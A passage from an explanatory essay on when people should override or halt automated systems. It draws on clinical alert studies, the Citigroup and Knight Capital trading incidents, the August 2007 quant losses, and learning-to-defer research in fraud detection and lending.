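*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and that reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. A high override rate isn't alarming by itself, because at a precision of 4.3%, an analyst who made no mistakes would dismiss 95.7% of her alerts. It matters much more which alerts she dismisses, and the wide range in appropriateness suggests that the override rate is a poor guide to that.

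At primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, doctors overrode 60% of 24,849 warnings about drug interactions, although the hospitals had already screened out many unimportant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 of these overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 included 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 that could have harmed the heart. A dangerous drug combination is worse than a needless change of prescription, so these overrides may have done harm on balance even though most were appropriate. The researchers drew the sample from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, who may not be typical.

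*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, and that only 29.4% of a sample of overrides were appropriate. Prescribers with 20 or fewer such alerts over three years overrode 70% on average, while the 40 prescribers with more than 20 overrode 90.5%. This is consistent with *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each alert as the number grows. But doctors who get many kidney alerts may have more patients with long-standing kidney disease, and may have already considered the warning on an earlier visit. The frequent overriders' decisions were only slightly less appropriate than the others'.

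A doctor can override an alert and still act on its warning. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). In these cases the doctor kept the drug but claimed to be following the alert's advice. Some no doubt did follow it, but others may have picked the reason that let them close the alert fastest.

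Evidence on reducing the number of alerts is thinner. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* mentions an academic medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later found to be clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept them.

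That improvement doesn't prove that doctors became more attentive. If the centre removed only insignificant alerts, each admission still produced about four significant ones, now among 12 alerts instead of 48. The share of alerts that were significant would have risen from 8% to 32%, and acceptance should rise even if doctors read each alert exactly as before. To find out whether patients were safer, the centre would have to count harmful prescriptions.

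*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes another hospital that asked its physicians which alerts bothered them most, then removed two kinds that posed minimal risk if omitted. One of them only told the doctor that a drug was powerful. Unlike raising the threshold, removing a rule that never identifies a real problem loses no detections. A bank could similarly check which of its monitoring rules have never led to an escalated case, and drop those before raising the threshold on the others.

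### 711 warnings

People can also dismiss warnings that are right. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the software created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

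The trader checked the order but looked at only one field. That field should have shown the total value, but a data feed was down and the software used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the largest British banks and investment firms, 65 of the warnings were *hard blocks*, which a trader can't override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. The hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

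An algorithm began selling the shares in small portions. Further controls blocked or suspended most of the orders, but the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed the mistake on a separate risk screen and cancelled the rest at 9:10. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Most of the 711 warnings repeated the same few messages for different stocks, for example that an order exceeded $50 million. The soft warning about the whole basket could have been the most useful, but it showed only that the total was unavailable for lack of market data. The PRA criticised the firm because traders could easily click through the pop-ups. Neither regulator reports how often traders saw such pop-ups on an ordinary day, so it is unclear whether alert fatigue played a part. Fewer warnings might not have been enough,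 because the trader accepted the second pop-up even though it showed a single total that was more than 3,000 times too large.

The people who monitored the trading did no better. Software sent 284 alerts about orders above $25 million to the team on duty, which was covering for absent colleagues and didn't escalate them. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

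Citigroup had also left the threshold too high on a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. The firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made large price moves common and a 5% limit would have caused many false alarms, and didn't review it again until after the incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

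The firm had an earlier problem with alerts in May 2018. A client wanted it to buy and sell the same large number of shares at the closing price, and the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or link related orders, and staff worked through the alerts in sequence. They resubmitted part of the purchase but saw the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. According to the PRA, the firm lost $2.7 million.

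The FCA fined Citigroup Global Markets £27,766,200 for the 2022 failures, and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA considered the main gap to be the lack of a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and London added one at $4 billion eleven days after the incident. A trader may have a good reason to exceed a soft limit of $100 million, so the firm can benefit from allowing an override there. But the firm had nothing to gain by letting the trader decide whether to sell $444 billion of shares that morning, because no private information could have justified it.

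## When should a person stop or change a running trading system?

The Citigroup trader took about 14 minutes to cancel a mistaken order, which the algorithm was selling in small portions. Other systems do far more damage in that time. At Knight Capital, an American broker, faulty software made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, or nearly 1,500 a second. In the five seconds a person might have needed to check one trade, the software would have made another 7,400.

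Nobody can have the final say over individual orders at that speed. A manager of a slower fund can still change a single position, but people in fast trading have to control the system in other ways. They can set price and size limits for orders in advance, which software enforces before an order leaves the firm. They can monitor totals, such as the firm's whole position. They can also use a *kill switch*, which cancels outstanding orders and blocks new ones but doesn't sell shares the firm has already bought.

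### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The main account of what went wrong is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again.

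A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer had a working counter. It traded more than 397 million shares from 212 small customer orders.

Knight's best chance to prevent this came before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the affected trading system and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who had understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to act.

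After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy later. If the position grew steadily, it passed $2 million in less than a second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where a position came from.

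Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system, and they looked for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they undid the latest change, a natural first step, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the system would have been safe whatever the cause.

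Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. If the loss had grown steadily, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. An automatic block at $100 million of positions would have taken effect after about 41 seconds, limiting the loss to perhaps $7 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule that governs brokers' access to the market.

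### What the trading rules require

That rule is Rule 15c3-5, and its European Union counterpart is RTS 6, a technical standard for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The table shows the American rule as the SEC described it in 2013 and the European one as it first applied in January 2018.

| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order goes out | Controls designed to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages, and on how often a strategy may repeat before a designated employee has to re-enable it |
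| Monitoring | Regular reviews of whether the controls work, and a yearly certification by the chief executive | Real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by a separate risk-control function, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | Procedures designed to manage the risks of market access, with no separate requirement for a kill switch | The ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

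The American rule, Rule 15c3-5, doesn't mention a kill switch, but the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule partly because staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the system. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

At its average pace, Knight would have added about $12 million of positions in the five seconds an alert can take, before anyone had read it. Firms therefore have to rely mainly on the limits. RTS 6 also makes overriding those limits much harder than clicking "Override soft warnings". A firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

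A firm can follow such rules literally and still miss the next fault. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

### Four days in August 2007

A trading system can also lose a lot of money while doing what its designers intended. In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds had the worst losses in their history. They held some shares and sold others short in equal amounts, so movements of the whole market should have roughly cancelled out.

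Funds like these rarely disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. The simulated fund holds $8 of positions, long and short combined, for every $1 of its own capital, which is roughly the leverage the strategy needed in 2006 to match its 1998 returns. The last column shows what happens to $100 of capital.

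| Day | Return | Capital at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.64% | $95.4 |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.33% | $84.6 |
| Thursday 9 August | −11.43% | $74.9 |
| Friday 10 August | +23.67% | $92.6 |

Khandani and Lo report a loss of 1.72% for the whole week, but they add up the daily returns, including Monday's gain. Compounding the returns for the four days in the table gives a loss of 7.4%.

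They suggest that a large fund or bank desk quickly sold a similar portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages, and that this moved prices against everyone with the same positions. Other funds cut their positions to limit the damage, which moved prices further. When the selling stopped, prices rebounded. The researchers call this explanation tentative because their evidence is indirect. A follow-up with transaction data, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), placed the start earlier, with a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August.

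Ignoring trading costs, a fund that sold everything on Thursday evening made a temporary loss of 25% permanent. One that halved its positions on Wednesday evening ended the week with $89.2. But a fund that sold everything on Tuesday evening kept $95.4, more than one that held on throughout. So stopping early would have worked, but a rule that stops trading after a daily loss of 4.64% would also have stopped the strategy once or twice in an ordinary year, judging by its returns in 2006 and assuming they were normally distributed.

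Some funds also may not have been able to keep their positions. If a fund starts with $800 of positions on $100 of capital and loses $25, the same positions go from 8 times its capital to 10.7 times. Its lenders may then demand more collateral or force it to sell. The fund could benefit from Friday's rebound only if its lenders let it keep its positions until then, and on Thursday evening nobody could be sure the rebound would come.

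### Malfunction or bad luck?

Knight's system was broken, while the funds' models were probably sound despite a week of heavy losses. The two problems call for different evidence. Knight could have spotted its error within seconds, without any opinion about the market, by comparing the shares it was buying with the shares its customers had ordered. A fund whose orders match its model's instructions has to judge whether the losses will continue, and returns are a slow and noisy guide to that.

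Market news may help a manager decide whether to step in. On 7 and 8 August, the main American share index rose while these funds lost heavily. A manager who noticed this could reasonably suspect that similar funds were selling, and a model based only on past prices wouldn't take that selling into account. She still couldn't tell how much those funds had left to sell.

A model can also stop working gradually. Before trading costs and leverage, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and 0.13% in 2007. That decline, visible for years, was a better reason to scale back the strategy than three bad days in August.

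In each case, the decision to stop is a comparison of expected costs. Let q be the probability that the system is faulty or that the losses will continue, L the further loss if it keeps running in that case, G the gain from keeping it running if all is well, and K the cost of stopping. Stopping is better if

q × L > (1 − q) × G + K,

which means that q has to be greater than (G + K) / (L + G).

Suppose an order system would lose $10 million in the next minute if it were faulty and earn $10,000 if it were sound, and halting it would cost $90,000 in delayed orders. Someone should stop it if there is even a 1% chance that it is faulty. Waiting for a diagnosis, as Knight did, makes sense only if the system can be paused in the meantime.

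A fund with $74.9 million left on that Thursday evening would lose $8.6 million on another day like Thursday and gain $17.7 million on a rebound like Friday's. If selling everything would cost, say, $1 million, it should sell only if it thinks the chance of further losses is above 71%. But if another day like Thursday would make its lenders close it down, leaving nothing, it would lose the whole $74.9 million, and it should sell if the chance is above 20%. Two managers with the same model and beliefs can therefore both be right even if one sells and the other holds.

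### Changes that nobody recorded

This comparison assumes that the firm knows which system is running. In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Two Sigma, a quantitative fund manager. According to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, the SEC said that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Staff had pointed out the weakness, but the firm took four years to address it. It agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

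A later complaint, the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), accuses one employee, Jian Wu, of secretly changing at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The changes allegedly made these models copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while he presented the results as new. Prosecutors allege in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, that he made the changes after the firm had approved the models, and that they helped him earn about $23 million in a year. No court has established any of this, and prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges. In an earlier court filing, he denied responsibility for the losses, blamed the firm's weak controls and, as Mint reports, said researchers commonly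 changed their own models without approval.

If he is right about that, the firm's problem went beyond one employee. An unrecorded change is dangerous even when an honest person makes it, because the firm then misjudges its risk. Suppose a fund makes ten bets, each with a standard deviation of $1 million. Their total has a standard deviation of about $3.2 million if the bets are unrelated, but $10 million if all ten are secretly the same bet. A manager who doesn't know the model has changed might respond to an unusually large loss by stopping a good model or blaming the market.

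Stempel reports for Reuters that the scheme began to unravel when employees noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with others than they expected. Software could check for changes more directly by comparing the running code and parameters with the approved version before trading starts, and blocking trading if they differ. This check would probably also have caught Knight's eighth server. The firm would still need a fast way to approve urgent changes, with a record of who made each one, the old and new values, and the reason.

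### Rules made in advance

A rule set in advance works even if the person on duty is frightened, hopeful or absent. The French savers who ignored more of their robo-adviser's alerts in falling markets show how conditions can affect a decision made in the moment. Fixed limits are clearly better for malfunctions, because a person would act too late and there is rarely a good reason to let a runaway system continue.

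Losses are harder. Many funds set a *stop-loss*, a rule to sell after losing a certain amount. Let μ be a strategy's expected yearly return, σ its yearly standard deviation and d the fall from its peak at which the fund stops. If returns are independent and normally distributed, and the fund adds them up without compounding, the average number of years until it stops is

(σ² / 2μ²) × (eˣ − x − 1), where x = 2μd / σ².

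For a strategy with an expected return of zero, this becomes d²/σ². The table compares such a strategy with one that earns an average of 10% a year. Both have a standard deviation of 10%.

| Stop after a fall of | Good strategy runs for | Worthless strategy runs for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year |
| 15% | 8 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years |

A stopping rule tight enough to catch a worthless strategy quickly will soon stop a good one too, while a looser rule lets the worthless one run for years. A manager could do better than either rule if she knows something the returns don't yet show, such as who is selling. But she will be under the most pressure to act when the evidence is hardest to interpret.

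Another weakness of a stop-loss is that it works as planned only if the fund can sell without moving prices. In August 2007, many funds with similar positions tried to sell at the same time. Khandani and Lo think that stop-loss rules and cuts in leverage spread the losses from fund to fund. Each fund's rule may have been sensible on its own, but testing it on past data would not have shown the effect of other funds' rules.

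A firm can combine rules and human judgment by letting a rule halt new orders or reduce positions, then leaving people to decide whether to sell the rest. Reversing a halt usually costs less than buying back a whole portfolio. It also makes sense to let any trader or technician stop a system but require a second person's approval to restart it, because a needless pause in fast trading normally costs less than another minute of losses like Knight's.

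A leveraged fund makes its most useful decision even earlier, when it chooses how much to borrow. With half the leverage, the simulated strategy would have been down 13% by Thursday evening instead of 25%, and down 2.8% by Friday. Its lenders would have had less reason to intervene, and its manager would have had more time to think. But it would also have earned about half as much in ordinary years, and Khandani and Lo expect competition for investors to push managers towards more leverage.

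## How should the work be divided, and what should the person be shown?

A firm whose software trades thousands of times a second can only give people control over the system as a whole. Lenders and fraud teams have minutes or hours for each case, so they can choose which cases a person decides and what that person sees, may change and must write down. Researchers have tested some of these choices in working firms and others only with simulated staff, and some common advice is based mostly on good sense.

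### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to get it right

In the oldest form of deferral, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a human reviewer. In 2018 Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how good the reviewer is, since a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, estimates the chance of error for both and sends each case to whichever has the lower expected cost.

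Suppose a bank has flagged three payments and its reviewer has time to check only one. The expected cost of a decision is the chance of a mistake times the cost of that mistake.

| Payment | Cost of a mistake | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | 40% | 35% | $400 | $350 |
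| B | $2,000 | 20% | 5% | $400 | $100 |
| C | $10,000 | 5% | 10% | $500 | $1,000 |

If the bank gives her the payment the model is least sure about, she gets A and saves $50 on average. If it gives her the one with the most at stake, she gets C, and the bank is $500 worse off. Under learning to defer, she gets B and saves $300. If she has time for a second payment, she should also take A, as long as her time costs less than $50.

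When a bank has several reviewers, the amount they save depends on who reviews which payment. Suppose Ann would save $300 on the first payment or $280 on the second, Ben would save $290 on the first or $50 on the second, and each has time for only one. If the software goes down the list and gives each payment to the best reviewer still free, Ann gets the first, Ben gets the second, and they save $350. If it assigns both payments together to save the most money, Ben gets the first, Ann gets the second, and they save $570.

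*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns whole batches in this way. Most earlier methods needed every reviewer's decision on every training case, which no bank has, but this system needs only one reviewer's decision per case. One model estimates whether a case is fraudulent, another predicts whether a particular reviewer would judge it correctly, and a solver then divides the batch within each reviewer's limit. Most of the researchers work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They train the two models separately because a fraud model trained only for the cases it will keep would do badly on the others if the reviewers were unavailable.

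In tests on alerts about new bank accounts, with teams of nine analysts, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%, which is roughly its lead over an earlier method that learns about each analyst separately. Judging from the reported figures, the reduction was about 13% compared with assigning alerts at random. In one of the six settings, the system did no better than random assignment.

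However, the analysts were simulated. The researchers produced each decision by flipping the correct answer with a probability that depended on the facts of the case and the model's score. They also made sure that each analyst's decisions would, on average, cost less than rejecting every flagged application. So the experiment shows that software can exploit patterns in reviewers' errors, but not that real analysts' errors have such patterns. The researchers also knew whether each application was fraudulent, which a bank seldom learns about the applications it rejects.

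### When a simple rule does better

Estimating each reviewer's errors takes a lot of data. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) simulated 50 fraud analysts and compared a simple rule with two much more complex methods that modelled each analyst's errors. The rule rejects the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, assigns the next highest to analysts at random until they are all busy, and accepts the rest. Card lenders who send middling scores to a reviewer do something similar.

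In a mixed team, the simple rule reduced losses by 16% to 19% compared with the model alone, and the methods that modelled each analyst reduced them by 14% to 17%. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds. If 50 analysts share 30,000 alerts and about 11% are fraudulent, each analyst sees fewer than 70 frauds, which is hardly enough for a model to learn which kinds she tends to miss. One of the more elaborate methods usually did best when the analysts were easier to predict, for example because they looked at only a few facts.

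The same simulations suggest that reviewers are more useful when they judge independently of the model. Some of the simulated analysts relied heavily on the model's score but were about as accurate overall as the standard ones. Under the simple rule, a team of these analysts reduced losses by 11%, while a standard team reduced them by 20%. A bank that trains its reviewers to agree with the model may therefore lose much of the benefit of having them.

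A later version of the work, *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making*, by Alves, Leitão and colleagues, reports that the simulated analysts resemble real ones in consistency and in how often they agree with each other. It also reports that the ranking of deferral methods changes a good deal depending on which analysts are available. A bank therefore can't simply adopt the method that ranked first in a published test.

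Deferral rules can also go out of date. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that deferral gets worse when the kind of cases a bank receives changes, because the software wrongly estimates both its own errors and the reviewers'. They choose between deferral policies using *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A model may give an applicant a 50% chance of being a fraudster because half of 1,000 similar applicants were, or because its data included no one like her. Only the second case suggests that the deferral rule may no longer apply. Both of their methods did better than existing ones in fraud-detection tests. In eye medicine, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that general measures of a model's uncertainty looked promising as a basis for deferral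 when the data changed.

Other recent methods drop assumptions that would never hold at a bank. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) allows for changes in a reviewer's accuracy as her workload grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) presents a method that learns from feedback that arrives late and only for cases the system sent to a person. Those conditions are closer to a fraud team's situation, although a lender would still have the selective labels problem.

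### Keeping the model's answer from the reviewer

Once the bank has sent a case to a person, it has to decide whether to show her the model's answer. An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it should. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The history, which the AI didn't have, improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

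Besides their correlation neglect, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

Dividing the cases between a person and an automated system can achieve complementarity even if nobody combines their opinions. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan files, of which 700 are clear and 300 are not.

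| Who decides | Right on clear files | Right on unclear files | Total right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 65% | 860 |
| Officer | 85% | 80% | 835 |
| Model on clear files, officer on unclear ones | 95% | 80% | 905 |

The gain depends on the software identifying the unclear files in advance. If it sorted the files at random, the same division would produce about 853 right answers, fewer than the model would produce alone.

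The radiology result also suggests that a bank might gain more by giving its officers time to phone the borrower than by improving the screen that displays the score. If the bank wants a person to decide every case, it can still choose what she sees. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops a method in which software learns from past decisions when extra information helps the person, and shows it only then.

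Loan officers may not make the same mistakes with AI predictions as radiologists, though. In the experiments at microloan companies, officers who worked with an algorithm did better than the algorithm alone, at least under some conditions.

### Reasons that contradict each other

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, with or without the algorithm's rationale. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone in all four conditions.

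The improvement came from a small number of cases. As Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Evaluators helped most when they noticed that its rationale contradicted itself. For example, the software might recommend rejecting a shopkeeper and list her steady income and clean repayment record as the main reasons. She might still be a bad risk, but something has probably gone wrong.

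Seeing the rationale hardly changed how often the evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. According to Lu, the bank benefited mainly from fewer wrongful rejections, with no significant rise in risky approvals. The evaluators' low-side overrides were therefore good ones. Differences between how a person and the algorithm judged applications led to more disagreement but not to better decisions.

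Too much disagreement made the results worse, and the break-even rule explains why. Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Its reasons clearly contradict each other in 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 18 of the 900 right ones. An evaluator who overrides these 48 recommendations corrects 30 decisions and spoils 18. If she also overrides recommendations with slight oddities, which appear in another 30 wrong recommendations and 117 right ones, she corrects 60 decisions and spoils 135 in total.

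The experiment varied what the evaluators saw. It didn't test the effect of telling them to be sceptical, although ASU News presents the study as evidence that officers should be encouraged to question AI. It also didn't assign evaluators a level of disagreement, so those who disagreed most may have done badly because they were worse at the job.

The cue might also disappear if a language model writes the rationale, since a fluent explanation could hide the contradiction. A bank that wants to use this cue should show its officers the factors themselves and check that those factors drive the score.

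### More facts, together with reasons

For *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators got, whether they worked with the algorithm and whether they saw its explanations. Evaluators didn't improve on the algorithm when they had only a large amount of information or only the explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the algorithm decided alone.

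A lender can reduce defaults by approving fewer people, so the default rate alone is a poor measure of skill. But *1 + 1 > 2?* also reports that predictions became more accurate and that gaps between men and women shrank. It attributes these improvements to the combination making evaluators think again. They connected a fact they had just noticed with others they had overlooked, and some of those connections corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

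For example, an algorithm's explanation may give an applicant's four house moves in two years as the main reason to reject her. An evaluator who sees only that explanation has no information to weigh against it, while one who sees only the full file might never think about the moves. An evaluator who sees both may notice that each move coincides with a new contract on a building site, and that the applicant's income rose each time.

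These results don't fully agree with those of Wang and colleagues, who found a benefit even with limited information and no rationale. The two studies may have measured success differently. Both are stronger evidence for lending than the radiology experiment, because their participants evaluated real loan applications at a lender.

Lu and Zhang also suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and giving people the cases whose facts don't form a consistent pattern. Card lenders often do the opposite and send applicants with middling scores to a reviewer. But an applicant may be close to the threshold because all the facts about her are average, which leaves a reviewer little to discover. Another may have a clearly bad score based on a mix of very good and very bad facts, one of which could be wrong. A bank could send its reviewers both kinds of applicant and compare how much their overrides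 earn per hour of work.

A bank can also respond to uncertain predictions one at a time, instead of withholding a whole group of cases from the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares hiding these predictions from the officer with showing them alongside a warning that slows her down. It cites research in which hiding uncertain predictions widened disparities between groups. Suppose a model is uncertain about 10% of long-standing residents and 40% of recent immigrants, because it was trained on few immigrants' files. If the bank hides uncertain predictions, immigrants will be four times as likely to depend on an officer's unaided judgement, including any prejudice she has. Warnings avoid that problem, but officers who see them all day may start dismissing them without reading them.

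### Correcting the input or changing the answer

A reviewer can change the system's final answer, or correct a fact the system uses and let it calculate again. For example, the reviewer could delete the two late payments on the electrician's file that belong to someone else, then rerun the scorecard. If her score rises from 664 to 695, she passes the cut-off of 680 and the software can set her credit limit in the usual way. If it rises only to 672, the reviewer learns that the late payments weren't the only problem. If he had simply approved her, he would have had to guess the right limit, and he wouldn't have learned how much the correction changed her score.

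The best evidence for adjusting inputs is the 4.92% rise in profit at a car-parts chain whose merchants could change the sales forecasts behind its stock orders. The experiment covered 17,476 products but only 24 merchants, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, so a few very good or very bad merchants could have affected the result.

The 4.92% in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* is also a comparison with full automation, so it shows only that letting merchants change the inputs was better than letting them change nothing. The chain had no group of merchants who could override the orders directly, so the result doesn't show whether changing the inputs is better than changing the final order.

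Forecasters can also feed their judgement into the model while it learns. *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting* (Van Hove, 2024), an opinion piece, describes research by Brau and colleagues in which this worked better than adjusting the model's forecast afterwards, in the laboratory and in most of the field tests. The stock-forecasting study used a similar method, in which a model learned how much weight to give analysts' opinions. The model can learn from past results that a planner is usually right about promotions and wrong about the weather, while a planner who adjusts the output has to know this about herself.

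Changing inputs has its own risks. An officer with an approval target can enter a generous estimate of the borrower's income, and the software will then recommend the loan. The recommendation and the decision now agree, so the bank's statistics won't show an override. The bank should keep the original input and score, and ask for proof of any input an officer changes.

### How large a change to allow

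In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* likewise lists extra control among the ways to reduce algorithm aversion. A firm could therefore let its staff adjust a forecast by up to, say, 10%. The cap would limit the damage they could do, and fewer of them would ignore the forecast altogether. This matters most where people are free to ignore the model, as many fund managers are. A bank that already requires its officers to start from the model's recommendation has less to gain.

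Small adjustments are often the least useful. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), a study of supply-chain planning by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, found that small and upward changes to forecasts tended to do little good or some harm. A planner usually needs a definite reason to double a forecast, such as a big promotion, but she may change it by 3% just because she feels she ought to contribute something. Upward changes may reflect hope as much as information. The same might be true in lending of changes that help loan officers meet a target.

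A 10% limit would therefore block some of the most valuable changes. The branch manager who knows that a street festival will raise demand at one cash machine from $100,000 to $200,000 could load only $110,000. The machine would still run out, and the limit would remove nine tenths of the benefit of knowing about the festival. If she also had a mistaken hunch that another machine needed only $80,000, the limit would halve the damage, since she could reduce its load only to $90,000.

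A firm with informed staff might do better with a minimum size for overrides than a maximum. The bank could ask the manager to leave each forecast alone unless she can name an event that changes it by at least 20%, and have a second person check very large changes. That would also save the time she now spends on minor adjustments. None of these studies tests such a minimum, and the 20% is only an illustration. A maximum still makes sense where one mistake could ruin the firm, as with the $444 billion order at Citigroup.

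*Against Your Better Judgment?* surveyed 149 forecasters and studied four cases in depth. It concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting judgmental adjustments. The survey shows how far companies depart from this advice, but measuring the gain from following it would take an experiment.

### Judging first and keeping a record

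Reviewers are often advised to write down their own judgement before they see the score. Otherwise, neither they nor the bank can tell what they would have thought without it. In the German savings-bank experiment, the bankers moved closer to the model's recommendations after seeing its rating. But every banker judged each loan before seeing the rating, so the experiment can't show whether judging first improved their final decisions. Judging first might even have made some of them defend their initial answer.

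The stronger argument for asking reviewers for a first judgement is that the bank needs these judgements to decide how much weight to give each reviewer. From a few hundred of them, it can estimate how accurate a reviewer is without the model and how strongly her errors correlate with the model's. The bank could limit the extra work by asking for a first judgement on a random tenth of files.

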